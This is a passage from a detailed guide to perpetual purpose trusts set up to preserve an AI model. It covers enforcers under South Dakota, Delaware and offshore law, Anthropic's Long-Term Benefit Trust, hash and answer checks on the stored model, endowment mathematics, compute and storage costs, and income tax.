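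Ellen cannot also be the trustee or a distribution trust advisor, who helps decide what the trust pays out. She can be the trust protector, someone other than the trustee who holds powers over the trust, such as amending it or replacing the trustee. If Ellen can replace the trustee herself, she may not need a lawsuit to remove a bad one. But Anna shouldn't give her the power to amend the purpose, because an enforcer who was tired of the job could then remove the purpose.

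A beneficiary of a hybrid purpose trust can't be its enforcer, so Clara is ineligible if she has a share of the fund. David may be ineligible too, and would be a bad choice anyway because he receives the money if the purpose ends.

The rules on removal are less reassuring because they let the trustee ask a court to remove the enforcer. The South Dakota Legislature lists the grounds as a serious breach of duty, unfitness or unwillingness to serve, "a significant and unjustified lack of cooperation or hostility", and a substantial change in circumstances that makes removal best for the purpose. An enforcer who keeps finding fault will probably seem hostile to the trustee. The word "unjustified" should protect her, but it isn't entirely clear that it also applies to hostility. Anna can use her right to add other procedures, such as requiring the judge to decide Ellen's complaint before considering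 whether to remove her.

Since 2023, an enforcer has also been able to appoint an individual or a corporate fiduciary as co-enforcer, unless the deed restricts this. A retired lawyer could appoint an engineer, for example. The co-enforcer normally leaves office when the appointing enforcer does, and can succeed that enforcer only if the deed allows it or provides no other way to fill the office. If the deed does not expressly grant the power to appoint, the enforcer must give thirty days' notice to the trustee and certain others, and an objection from any of them blocks the appointment unless a court approves it. A trustee who wants to avoid scrutiny could therefore delay an expert's appointment. Anna can prevent this by expressly granting the power in the deed.

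### Delaware's rules

Delaware law leaves more to the deed. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets the settlor appoint an enforcer. If she hasn't, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery may appoint one. Unless the deed provides otherwise, anyone with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A researcher who uses the Model might qualify, but someone who only supports preserving old software would not.

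The deed can also give one person exclusive standing, so nobody else may sue to enforce the trust. This prevents lawsuits by quarrelsome relatives and online campaigners who want the Model for themselves. But if that person loses interest, nobody else can hold the trustee to the purpose.

Since August 2025, a Delaware enforcer has been a fiduciary by default, but the trust deed can relieve her of fiduciary duties. According to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), the reform also made enforcers subject to the rules for trustees on liability for breach, time limits for claims and awards of legal fees. Anyone who accepts the role submits to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts.

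Together, these options could undo much of what the statute does, though each is fairly harmless alone. An enforcer with exclusive standing and no fiduciary duty can ignore a breach that nobody else may challenge. The Model would then be in nearly the same position as Fido in the Restatement's example, whose support depended on B's willingness. Anna should keep the fiduciary duty, and if she grants exclusive standing, she should make it lapse when the enforcer fails to act on a written complaint within, say, sixty days.

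The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* let Anna sue to enforce the trust while she is alive. They also let her designate enforcers who have not yet been born, which few statutes state so clearly.

### Enforcers offshore

In the Cayman Islands, only an enforcer can sue to enforce a STAR trust, even if the trust also has human beneficiaries. The enforcer has the same rights to information as an ordinary beneficiary. The deed can make enforcement either a right, which the enforcer may neglect, or a duty, which the law presumes to be fiduciary and which Anna would want.

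Bermuda doesn't require an enforcer. Its Supreme Court can act on an application from a person appointed under the deed, the settlor (unless the deed excludes her), a trustee, or anyone else with a sufficient interest. If none of them is able and willing, the Attorney General can apply. This protects a trust whose enforcer has stopped acting better than South Dakota's rules do, although an attorney general may not give much priority to a private chatbot.

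The British Virgin Islands and Jersey both require the trust deed to appoint an enforcer and to provide for a replacement. In Jersey, a trustee can't also be the enforcer, and a trustee who has reason to think that the enforcer is unfit or unwilling to act must ask the court to replace him. Guernsey also bars a trustee from being the enforcer, and it gives the enforcer a fiduciary duty to enforce the trust.

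### When the enforcer and the trustee agree

Even when the offices of enforcer and trustee are separate, the people who hold them can become friends. For example, Frank might succeed Ellen as enforcer and agree with the trust company's director that paying to run a chatbot from the 2020s is silly.

They could try to end the trust openly and give the money to David. In Delaware this would be easiest during Anna's lifetime. Section 3342 allows a modification, even one that violates a material purpose, if the settlor, every serving fiduciary, every serving enforcer and any beneficiaries give their written consent or non-objection. Anna can therefore refuse while she has capacity. If she develops dementia, an agent can consent for her under a power of attorney that expressly allows it, or, failing that, a guardian can consent with a court's approval. If David is the agent, he, Frank and the trust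 company could abolish the purpose between them. The section lets Anna exclude its use in the deed, and she should consider doing so.

After Anna's death, section 3342 can no longer be used because it requires her consent. Counsel Stack's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) describes a further protection, under which nobody may alter a non-charitable purpose except through section 3342 or Delaware's *cy pres* procedure. But Frank and the trust company can still sign a nonjudicial settlement agreement, a binding agreement about the trust that needs no judge. It may not violate a material purpose, but it may interpret the deed, approve accounts and settle the trustee's liability. They could agree that "keep running" means one start every ten years, approve the last decade's accounts and release the trust company from any claim. A later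 enforcer who learned of the agreement could ask the Court of Chancery to rule it invalid.

The trust company could also turn off the servers and keep charging its fee, while Frank collects his own and asks no questions. This seems more likely than an open termination, because both would lose their income if the trust ended. It would also leave no document for anyone to challenge.

South Dakota's rules don't remove this danger. An enforcer there may "consent to, waive, or object to" any matter about the trust. Frank would breach his duty by waiving a serious failure, but the enforcer provisions don't expressly give any outsider the right to complain. The statute lets the trustee seek his removal, but the trust company would probably not want a stricter replacement.

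David might complain, because the fees reduce what he may eventually receive. But he would rather have the trust ended than the Model restarted, so Anna can't rely on him.

She needs enforcers with different reasons to care. She could appoint a relative, an engineer and a software archive, and allow each to sue alone. The archive would notice problems quickly if it used the Model for research. The deed could let any descendant or researcher whom the trustee had refused access go to court after giving notice, without making any of them a beneficiary. It could also require the yearly test results to be public and a judge to approve any release of the trustee. Collusion would still be possible, but Frank would have to persuade several people instead of one.

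### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI company Anthropic already has a Delaware purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors through a special class of company stock called Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside counsel who helped draft the trust in 2023, describe its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust operates under section 3556, the section Anna would use. Its purpose mirrors the company's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to ensure that Delaware law and jurisdiction apply.

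The agreement for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the trustees are not the enforcers, but this is normal, since an enforcer exists to control the trustees. The choice of enforcers is more open to criticism. The trust is supposed to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public's, but stockholders have good reason to sue trustees who sacrifice too much profit and little reason to sue those who sacrifice too little.

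Morley and colleagues list three ways to make major amendments. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on them. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders, whose required size rises over time, can make them without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this last route "a kind of failsafe". It protects investors from wayward trustees, but it also lets some of the people who can enforce the trust change it, which Anna should avoid.

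According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust agreement was not public as of October 2026, and the company's public certificate of incorporation gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. If stockholders could still remove the trust's powers, the mechanism was presumably in the unpublished agreement.

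Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but its stock carries no economic rights and no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally. A single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on those matters. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the trust's power has no expiry date, while the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in that company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

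The Long-Term Benefit Trust is good evidence that lawyers will rely on section 3556 for something valuable, but weaker evidence about enforcement over centuries, because its enforcers are alive, rich and closely interested in what the trustees do. Anna's trust may have nobody like that. But she could borrow the term that lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidences or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. A similar clause would give Ellen more than the accounts without exposing everyone's private chats.

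### Filling the office for centuries

The simplest method is a list of names. Anna knows Ellen and can judge whether she is stubborn enough. But everybody Anna knows will probably be dead within a century, and she may know the youngest people on her list least. Delaware lets her name enforcers who are not yet born, so she can write "my eldest living descendant who is willing", though that person may dislike the Model or want David's share.

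A company serving as enforcer has no natural lifespan, and a professional firm will have insurance and staff. However, it may merge with the trust company or depend on it for other business. South Dakota forbids the trustee from being the enforcer but doesn't expressly forbid the trustee's sister companies, so the deed should exclude them. A firm can also raise its fees, or resign if it decides the work is no longer worthwhile.

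A self-renewing committee chooses its own new members, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Membership has changed quickly. Anthropic thanked two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, when it announced a new one. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trust had appointed the economist Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. Of the four trustees whom Lichtenberg lists that month, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, had served since 2023, and one seat was empty.

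Replacing members lets a committee continue, but each generation picks people who share its views. After ten generations, the members might sincerely believe that Anna would have wanted a better model instead. A small committee can also lose so many members that it can no longer appoint new ones. Anna could let an outside institution fill any seat that stays empty for six months, and require new members to confirm in writing that they have read the purpose and will enforce it. An even number of members makes deadlock more likely. Morris Nichols reports that since July 2026, two people holding the same fiduciary office in Delaware must act unanimously unless the deed provides otherwise, while three or more can act by majority.

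Court appointment is the last resort in both states. A court will probably outlast any committee, but the judge may know nothing about AI models, and somebody has to tell the court that the enforcer's position is vacant. The person most likely to know is the trustee, who is also the least likely to object to having no enforcer.

An empty enforcer's office is especially dangerous in Delaware. Every serving enforcer must agree to a section 3342 modification, so a vacancy removes a veto. The state's 2026 procedure for filling vacancies, under which David might choose the trustee, now covers enforcers too, but an enforcer's office must be filled only if the deed or the law requires it. Anna's deed should require the office to be filled, and should stop the trustee from signing any settlement or modification while it is vacant.

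She will probably do best to name Ellen as enforcer, followed by two named successors, then a committee with an outside institution that fills its vacancies, and finally the court.

### Who pays the enforcer

The trust normally pays the enforcer, so the trustee controls the fee of the person investigating it. Anna can reduce this dependence by fixing the fee in the deed, linking it to inflation and making part of it payable only when the enforcer delivers the yearly test report. No competent person will want the job if the fee is too small, but a very large fee may make the enforcer reluctant to start a dispute that could lose her the job.

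Lawsuits are a bigger problem because both sides may spend the money meant for maintaining the Model. If Ellen and the trust company each took $150,000 in legal costs from the $3 million fund, the dispute would use up a tenth of it. The Delaware Code lets a court order a trustee that breached its duty to repay legal fees it took from the fund, but that happens after the case, if at all. Anna could set aside a reserve that only the enforcer can draw on, with a court's approval required above a certain amount. Otherwise, a trustee might win by waiting until Ellen could no longer afford her lawyer.

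### Checks on the model

Ellen can inspect files more precisely than most enforcers can inspect a house or a horse, but the details of each test matter. For example, the deed contains the correct hash, so a lazy trustee could copy it into the annual report without opening the file.

She can prevent this by sending the trustee a random number that it has never seen. The trustee puts the number in front of the file, runs the hash formula on the two together and returns the result, which Ellen compares with the result from her own copy. Reading a 140-gigabyte file takes about five minutes at 500 megabytes a second. Anna could also seal 500 random numbers with their answers before she dies, so that an enforcer with no copy of the Model could open one pair a year until about 2540. A correct answer shows only that the trustee could read one good copy on that day. The trustee could answer every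 request from the same disk, so somebody still has to visit the storage sites occasionally to check that there are three copies.

A test restoration checks whether the files are still usable. Ellen picks one of the copies, and an engineer who doesn't work for the trustee rebuilds the Model from it on an empty machine. The machine has no internet connection, so the engineer can't download a missing program that might be unavailable next year. The report should list everything that needed repair, because if a restoration succeeds only after three weeks of improvised fixes, a later one might fail.

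Ellen can then put fixed questions to the Model and compare its answers with those Anna recorded. A trustee with the full list could store the answers and play them back, so the enforcers should keep some questions secret and use fresh ones each year. They should also ask enough questions to detect a cheaper substitute. If a substitute matches the original on 90 per cent of the questions, it has about a 12 per cent chance of matching on all of 20 chosen at random, but only about half a per cent on all of 50. A genuine copy on new chips may also differ occasionally, so the deed should allow a few mismatches and require enough questions to distinguish a genuine copy from a substitute.

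Usage logs record when the Model was running, who asked for it and how long they waited. Ellen needs the times and outcomes of requests but not the conversations, which may be intensely private if the Model is a companion. The trustee produces the logs and could falsify them, so Ellen should compare them with the hosting company's bills. The easiest check is to have someone entitled to use the Model ask for it, without telling the trustee that the request is a test.

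### AI systems as enforcers

A future AI system could run most of these checks every hour without losing attention or befriending the director, but it can't be the enforcer under present law. Delaware's statute requires a "person", and South Dakota lets an enforcer appoint only an individual or a corporate fiduciary as co-enforcer. Because an AI system is property, it can't accept an appointment, pay damages for a breach from its own money or answer to a court for disobeying an order. Delaware allows the enforcer to be relieved of fiduciary duty, but the enforcer must still be a person. An AI system can't be the trustee either, because a trustee also has to own the trust property.

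Anna could appoint a company and require its managers to follow an AI system's output. The company would then be the enforcer, and a court would hold the company and perhaps its managers responsible. If the company is a fiduciary, following the output without thinking would be risky for the managers, since the output is unlikely to be a good defence for failing to sue.

A monitoring system is more practical in an advisory role. The deed could require the enforcer to use one that checks the hashes, tests the Model's answers and compares the accounts with the bills. If the system reported the same failure three times in a month, the enforcer would have to investigate and either act or give written reasons for not acting. Her successors and a judge could read those reasons later. The system should run on a machine that the trustee doesn't control, and the enforcer will need to replace the system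 as technology changes.

The Model would be a poor monitor. Its answers are useful evidence that it is running, but the trustee writes the Model's instructions and could make it report that everything is fine. If its answers indicated neglect, Ellen would have a reason to check the servers, but she would still need the accounts and test results to prove anything in court.

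## Working out how much money the trust needs

Anna's trustee has to pay for storage, servers, engineers, Ellen's fee and its own fee every year, indefinitely. Whether $3 million is enough depends on how much the first year costs, how the costs change afterwards and how much the fund earns.

### The endowment formula

Suppose the trust owes a bill of C at the end of its first year, and the bill then changes by a fraction g each year after allowing for inflation. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, g is −0.10. The fund earns r a year after inflation, tax and fees. To have C ready in a year's time, Anna must set aside C / (1 + r) today. For the second year's bill she needs C(1 + g) / (1 + r)², and for the third C(1 + g)² / (1 + r)³. Each amount equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + r). As long as r is larger than g, the amounts shrink quickly enough for their endless sum to be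 finite:

E = C / (r − g)

E is the endowment, the sum Anna has to put in at the start. If the annual bill starts at $1,000 and rises with inflation, and the fund earns a real 2.5 per cent a year, she needs $40,000. The trustee spends the $1,000 the fund earns each year, in real terms, and leaves the rest invested. If the bill falls by 10 per cent a year, she needs only $8,000, because the trustee can spend some of the capital early and still cover the smaller bills later.

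The formula fails when g equals or exceeds r, because costs then grow at least as fast as the fund and no sum is large enough. When g is only slightly below r, a small change in either rate greatly changes the sum needed. With r at 2.5 per cent, the trust needs a hundred times the first bill if costs rise by 1.5 per cent a year, and two hundred times if they rise by 2 per cent.

Some of the costs of a trust for a model will probably fall and others will probably rise, so Anna should apply the formula to each cost separately and add up the results.

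### Storing the files

Storage is cheap. In *Archival Storage* (2025), David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, reports that Amazon's Glacier Deep Archive service charged $10,900 a year to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and $49,550 to retrieve it all within a month. If Anna's Model has 70 billion weights and takes up 140 gigabytes, storing three copies at those prices costs less than $5 a year. Retrieving all three once a year to check their hashes costs about $21. For a model with a trillion weights, at 2,000 gigabytes a copy, storage costs about $65 a year and the annual retrieval about $297.

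Cloud storage may cost more than the price list suggests. Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) cites a survey by Wasabi, a storage company, in which about half the organisations had exceeded their cloud storage budgets. They spent roughly double the advertised storage price because of fees that are hard to predict.

The trustee could buy disks instead. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46% since September* lists a 24-terabyte drive at $500. Three of these drives, replaced every five years, would cost $300 a year, and each could hold more than a hundred copies of the Model.

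Anna's deed also requires the trustee to start the Model once a year. Models of this size run on specialized chips called accelerators, and Nvidia's H100 is a common one. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026. Two H100s can hold the uncompressed Model, so a one-day test costs about $190. An allowance of $500 a year for storage, checks and the test leaves some margin.

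The people cost far more than the files. Suppose the trust company charges $8,000 a year, Ellen $4,000 and the accountant $3,000. These are guesses, and a trust company might want more for such an unusual trust. Adding $500 for the files brings the total to $15,500 a year. At a real return of 2.5 per cent, that requires an endowment of $620,000, of which $20,000 is for the files.

Even this may be too little, because professional fees tend to follow wages, which usually rise faster than prices over long periods. If the $15,000 in fees grows by 1 per cent a year after inflation, paying it would take $1 million instead of $600,000. If it grows by 2.5 per cent, no fund is big enough. AI might make accountants and engineers cheaper, but Anna can't count on that. She could save much more by sharing one trust and one enforcer with other settlors. If fifty of them did this, each model would cost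 little more than its storage.

Many trust companies charge a percentage of the fund instead of a fixed fee. A charge of 1 per cent a year would cut a return r of 2.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so the trust would need an endowment two thirds larger to cover its other costs.

### Running the model

A large model may need a server with eight accelerators. At $2 an hour each, running them continuously costs $140,160 a year. Paying for this would take an endowment of about $5.6 million if prices stay flat, or $1.1 million if they fall by 10 per cent a year for ever.

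Prices in late 2026 were higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the October level of an index of completed rentals. That index gives more weight to large customers, so a small trust might pay closer to the advertised prices, for which Sarı's medians were $3.26 an hour for reserved chips and $3.92 for chips rented on demand.

| Price per chip per hour | Eight chips for a year | Endowment if prices stay flat | Endowment if prices fall 10% a year |
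|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (illustration) | $140,160 | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $192,019 | $7.7 million | $1.5 million |
| $3.26 (advertised, reserved) | $228,461 | $9.1 million | $1.8 million |
| $3.92 (advertised, on demand) | $274,714 | $11.0 million | $2.2 million |

None of these sums includes administration. They all use a real return of 2.5 per cent.

Anna's Model is smaller. If the trustee compresses it to 35 gigabytes, it fits on one H100, which at $2.74 an hour costs about $2,000 a month, the same as Ben paid in the earlier examples. The uncompressed Model needs two chips, or about $48,000 a year. At 2.5 per cent, $3 million produces $75,000 a year, enough for two chips and the $15,000 of administration, with about $12,000 left for engineers.

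Running the Model on request is far cheaper. A hundred hours a year on two chips costs $784, even at the on-demand price. Running it continuously costs another $47,000, and Anna gets very little for that money unless she cares about the machine being on when nobody is using it.

### Whether computing will keep getting cheaper

The endowment for eight chips at $2.74 is five times larger if prices stay flat than if they fall by 10 per cent a year. Nobody can know how prices will change over a century, and recent prices should make a settlor cautious.

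*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In 2025, most people in the business had expected H100 rents to drop as newer chips arrived. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked about even a modest cluster had sold out, so a trust with enough money might still have had trouble finding a server.

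Sarı's figures by age of chip are more encouraging for someone with an old model. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, about 22 per cent a year. For chips from 2020 to 2023, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These medians are only a rough guide because the listings behind them change from month to month. A trustee could save money by moving the Model to older chips as they get cheaper, until hosting companies throw them away.

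A newer chip can also lower the cost of each answer without being cheaper to rent. Nvidia's B200 rents for $7.99 an hour, about twice as much as an H100, so each answer costs less only if the B200 does more than twice the work. This mainly helps a model with many users. A model that is idle most of the time needs memory more than speed, and memory has become much more expensive. StoreHub (2026) reports that a terabyte of ordinary server memory went from about $4,100 in the third quarter of 2025 to $14,400 in the first quarter of 2026.

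Prices might also fall for a while and then stop. Suppose eight chips cost $192,019 in the first year, and the price falls by 10 per cent a year for ten years and then stays level after inflation. Anna would need an endowment of about $3.2 million, twice what she would need if the price never stopped falling. If the price falls for twenty years before levelling off, she needs about $2 million. Prices in the first two decades therefore matter most, and she can estimate those better than prices in the year 2200.

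### Hardware, electricity and engineers

A trust that buys its own server pays in lumps. If a server costs P and the trustee replaces it every R years, the endowment for the first purchase and all the replacements is

P / (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^R)

Suppose a server costs $300,000 and lasts six years. Anna needs about $2.2 million if the price stays flat, or $550,000 if it falls by 10 per cent a year. These figures are much lower than those for renting, but they leave out the building, repairs, security and somebody to restart the machine at night. Buying also makes the trust depend on the price at the time a server needs replacing. If servers cost twice as much when the old one fails, the trustee has to find an extra $300,000 at once or leave the Model off until the price comes down.

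A busy server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $8,760 a year, less than 5 per cent of the cost of renting the same chips. To cover this for ever, the trust needs $350,000 if the price of electricity rises only with inflation, or $1.75 million if it rises 2 per cent a year faster. More efficient chips would probably offset some of that increase.

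The trust must also pay to keep the software usable, which is the cost Anna is most likely to forget. If an engineer has to port the Model every five years for $30,000, the endowment for that work alone is about $228,000. If engineers' pay rises by 1 per cent a year after inflation, it is about $392,000. The cost is the same whether the Model runs all day or the trustee only keeps it in working order, and it doesn't depend on how many people use it.

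### Earlier attempts to pay once for ever

In 2010, Princeton University began offering its researchers permanent storage for a single payment. Goldstein and Ratliff (2010), in *DataSpace*, calculated the charge with the replacement formula above, but left out investment returns. They assumed that disks would get 20 per cent cheaper every year and that the university would replace them every four years. Disk storage that initially cost $1.81 a gigabyte would therefore cost $3.07 a gigabyte to provide for ever. Tape backups added $2.40, based on a cost of 24 cents in the first year that fell by 10 per cent annually. The university rounded the total of $5.47 up to $6.

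Goldstein and Ratliff assumed that storage prices would fall by 20 per cent a year, which they called conservative. The prices Princeton had paid for two kinds of disk had fallen by only 16 and 17 per cent a year, so Goldstein and Ratliff relied on switching to newer kinds of storage to make up the difference.

Disks then improved more slowly. In *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), Rosenthal reported that the data a disk could hold per square inch was growing by 8 per cent a year. In his 2026 notes, he put the rate since about 2010 at around 11 per cent. If Princeton's disk prices had fallen by 11 per cent a year, the full charge should have been about $7.26. If they had fallen by 8 per cent a year, the disks alone would have needed $6.38.

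Density is only a rough guide to price, but shop prices have followed a similar pattern. Consumer disks sold for about $50 a terabyte in 2010. The 24-terabyte drive at $500 costs about $21 a terabyte, a fall of roughly 5 per cent a year before inflation, including the recent jump. But Rosenthal calculates that the price of Amazon's archive storage fell by a factor of about six in real terms in the six years to 2025, and guesses that Amazon keeps the data on tape. A trustee who can switch between kinds of storage may therefore still save a lot, though nobody in 2010 could have known which kind to choose.

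If its estimate was wrong, Princeton could raise the charge for new data, and it paid for staff and buildings out of other funds. Anna's trust can do neither. Goldstein and Ratliff argued that staff costs per gigabyte fall anyway, because each administrator looks after more data every year. That applies to a growing archive, but Anna's trust will hold the same 140 gigabytes in 2100, so the trustee's fee can't be spread over more data.

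In *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (2012), David Rosenthal, Daniel Rosenthal and colleagues doubted that a fund could simply rely on falling storage prices. They simulated a fund that paid to store data for 100 years, with interest rates based on the previous twenty years of inflation-protected US government bonds. When storage got 25 per cent cheaper every year, a slightly larger endowment turned almost certain failure into almost certain success. When prices fell more slowly, the endowment had to be much larger, and the right size was harder to predict.

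Rosenthal and colleagues also tested a sudden doubling of disk prices that lasted a year, like the one in 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed about 40 per cent of the world's capacity to make disks. The spike did little harm if prices were otherwise falling fast, but a lot if they were falling slowly, particularly when it came in the year the disks needed replacing. They warned that they had not checked their model against real archives, so its exact figures deserve little weight. But their main forecast, that the rapid fall in disk prices would slow and might even stop, has held up well. The disk industry's plan at the time allowed for improvements of up to 20 per cent a year, which turned out to be too hopeful.

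Arweave, a storage network that pays its members in its own digital currency, uses far more cautious price assumptions. According to Permaweb Journal, a publication from within the project, a user pays at the start for 200 years of storage at current prices. By the endowment formula, that payment covers storage for ever, even with no investment return, provided costs fall by at least half a per cent a year. The project had not needed to draw on its endowment in nearly seven years. However, the endowment consists of Arweave's own tokens, which could lose their value just when the members need paying. The payment also covers only storage, so Anna might use Arweave for a fourth copy of an open-weight model but not as a replacement for the trust.

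### The chance of running out

The formula assumes the same return every year, but actual returns vary. Suppose Anna funds the storage trust with exactly $620,000 and it loses 30 per cent in the first year. After paying that year's bills, it has $418,500. Even if it earns 2.5 per cent in every later year, it runs out about 46 years after the loss.

A fund that relies on falling costs is much more fragile, because its largest bills come first. One example is the $1.5 million fund for eight chips whose price falls by 10 per cent a year. The same loss in the first year would leave it with about $883,000, and it would run out less than eight years later, even if prices kept falling as planned.

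Good years may make up for bad ones, so Anna needs to know how often a fund of a given size would fail. Suppose the real return varies at random around an average of 2.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In about two years out of three, the return is then between −7.5 and 12.5 per cent. If the trustee spends the same real amount every year, actuaries have an exact formula for this situation. With these numbers, the chance that the money ever runs out is

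1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = 200C / E

For the storage trust, with C at $15,500, the results are:

| Fund | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|
| $620,000 | 73% |
| $1,240,000 | 24% |
| $1,860,000 | 9% |
| $2,480,000 | 4% |

A fund of the size the simple formula recommends will therefore probably fail at some point, though perhaps not for centuries. One reason is that ups and downs reduce compound growth. A fund that loses 10 per cent and then gains 10 per cent ends up 1 per cent below where it started. The trustee also has to sell investments to pay the bills in bad years, which leaves less to grow when markets recover.

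On these assumptions, Anna's $3 million has about a 2 per cent chance of ever running out if it is used only for storage. The calculation leaves out wars, fraud, bad trustees and new taxes, so the real risk must be higher. A large surplus also carries a legal risk, because a court may have the power to reduce a fund it considers larger than the purpose needs.

The trustee can lower the risk by spending less after a bad year. It can switch off the servers for a year without lasting damage, but it can't skip the storage bill. Anna could also have the trustee hold inflation-protected government bonds, whose real return is fixed if they are kept to maturity. The longest American ones last thirty years, so the trustee would then have to buy new ones at whatever rate was available.

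### Income tax and the question of server bills

An ordinary American trust usually pays little tax on income it distributes, because it deducts the distributions and the beneficiary reports them as income. The Treasury's *Reg. 1.661(a)-2 Deduction for Distributions to Beneficiaries* sets out which payments count. This arrangement is hard to apply to a trust for a model, because a model doesn't file a tax return on which to report the income.

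The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered the same difficulty for pets in Revenue Ruling 76-486 in 1976. It did not let a trust deduct its spending on an animal as a distribution, because then nobody would pay tax on the money. But the trustee had spent the income instead of saving it, so the IRS thought the usual, higher trust rates would be unfair and applied the rates for a married person filing separately. Simmons explains that Congress later gave trusts their own rate table, which weakened the ruling's reasoning about rates. Most commentators now expect a purpose trust to pay the trust rates on everything it spends this way. Simmons's authorities include *Max's Taxes*, Beyer and Wilkerson's article on pet trusts.

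Those rates rise very steeply. For 2026 they are:

| Taxable income of a trust | Federal rate |
|---|---|
| Up to $3,300 | 10% |
| $3,300 to $11,700 | 24% |
| $11,700 to $16,000 | 35% |
| Over $16,000 | 37% |

A single person doesn't reach the 37 per cent rate until $640,600 of taxable income. A trust pays a further 3.8 per cent on investment income above $16,000, which brings the top rate on interest to 40.8 per cent. The top rate on most dividends and long-term gains is 23.8 per cent.

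A trust can still deduct some expenses before it works out its taxable income, but it is uncertain whether server bills are among them. The 1976 ruling didn't deal with expenses. Simmons suggests that a deductible expense usually either preserves something the trust owns, as when a trustee mends a fence, or becomes taxable income for the person who receives it. Server bills seem to do both, since paying them keeps the Model working and the hosting company pays tax on its profits. He adds that the expense has to be reasonable, so a trust for a dog could perhaps deduct dog food but not lobster. By that standard, a trust might not be able to deduct the cost of eight accelerators for a model that fits on one.

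The IRS has a good argument against deducting the server rent, however. Individuals can no longer deduct most miscellaneous investment expenses, and a trust can generally deduct such costs only if they arise because the property is in a trust. A trustee's fee qualifies, and Ellen's fee as enforcer probably does too, since an individual owner wouldn't need an enforcer. But many individuals rent servers to run chatbots for their own enjoyment, and they can't deduct the rent. The trust would have a stronger case if it charged users and ran the Model as a business, but that would be hard to show with only one visitor a month.

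For a trust with enough interest income, deducting $192,019 in server bills would save about $78,000 a year in tax. But the trust may not be able to deduct them, so Anna should budget as if it can't.

Simmons reports some ways that commentators on pet trusts have suggested to reduce the trust's tax. One is to make the pet's carer a beneficiary, so that the trust deducts the payments and the carer pays the tax on them. For a model, this would give the engineer or the hosting company an interest in the trust, and with it the right to interfere that Delaware's 2025 amendment was designed to deny them. A simpler suggestion is to invest in municipal bonds, whose interest is free of federal income tax. They usually pay less than taxable bonds, but may still leave a trust in the top bracket with more to spend.

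### What tax does to the return

Income tax takes a large share of a perpetual fund's real return because it applies to the whole return, including the part that only keeps up with inflation. Suppose the fund earns 5 per cent a year after fees and inflation is 2.5 per cent. Without tax, r is 2.5 per cent. The next table shows r at the two top federal rates, and the endowment needed for eight chips at $2.74 an hour.

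| Tax on the whole return | r | Endowment if prices stay flat | Endowment if prices fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50% | $7.7 million | $1.5 million |
| 23.8% (dividends and gains) | 1.31% | $14.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 40.8% (interest) | 0.46% | $41.7 million | $1.8 million |

Tax makes little difference if computing keeps getting cheaper, because the trustee spends most of the money before it has earned much. If prices stay flat, tax matters more than anything else in the calculation. The table somewhat understates the after-tax return on shares, since the trust pays tax on a gain only when it sells. A trustee who sells rarely can keep r well above 1.31 per cent.

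The storage trust is taxed more lightly at first. A fund of $620,000 earning 5 per cent interest receives $31,000 a year. If it deducts its $15,000 in fees, it owes about $3,850 in tax on the rest, but it needs that money. A fund that held only taxable bonds would need about $1.46 million to pay its bills and the tax and keep up with inflation.

Anna may be able to postpone the problem. If she keeps certain powers over the trust, federal law treats its income as her own while she is alive. She then pays the tax out of her other money, so the fund grows faster.

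### Other taxes

Another advantage of South Dakota is that it has no state income tax. Delaware taxes resident trusts but lets them deduct income saved for beneficiaries who live elsewhere. A trust with no beneficiaries may not be able to use that deduction. Michigan generally counts a trust as resident if the settlor lived there when the trust became irrevocable, and taxes its income at 4.25 per cent, except when the trustees, assets, beneficiaries and administration are all outside the state. Anna's South Dakota trust company should get advice on Michigan tax in the first year, because David might also live in Michigan.

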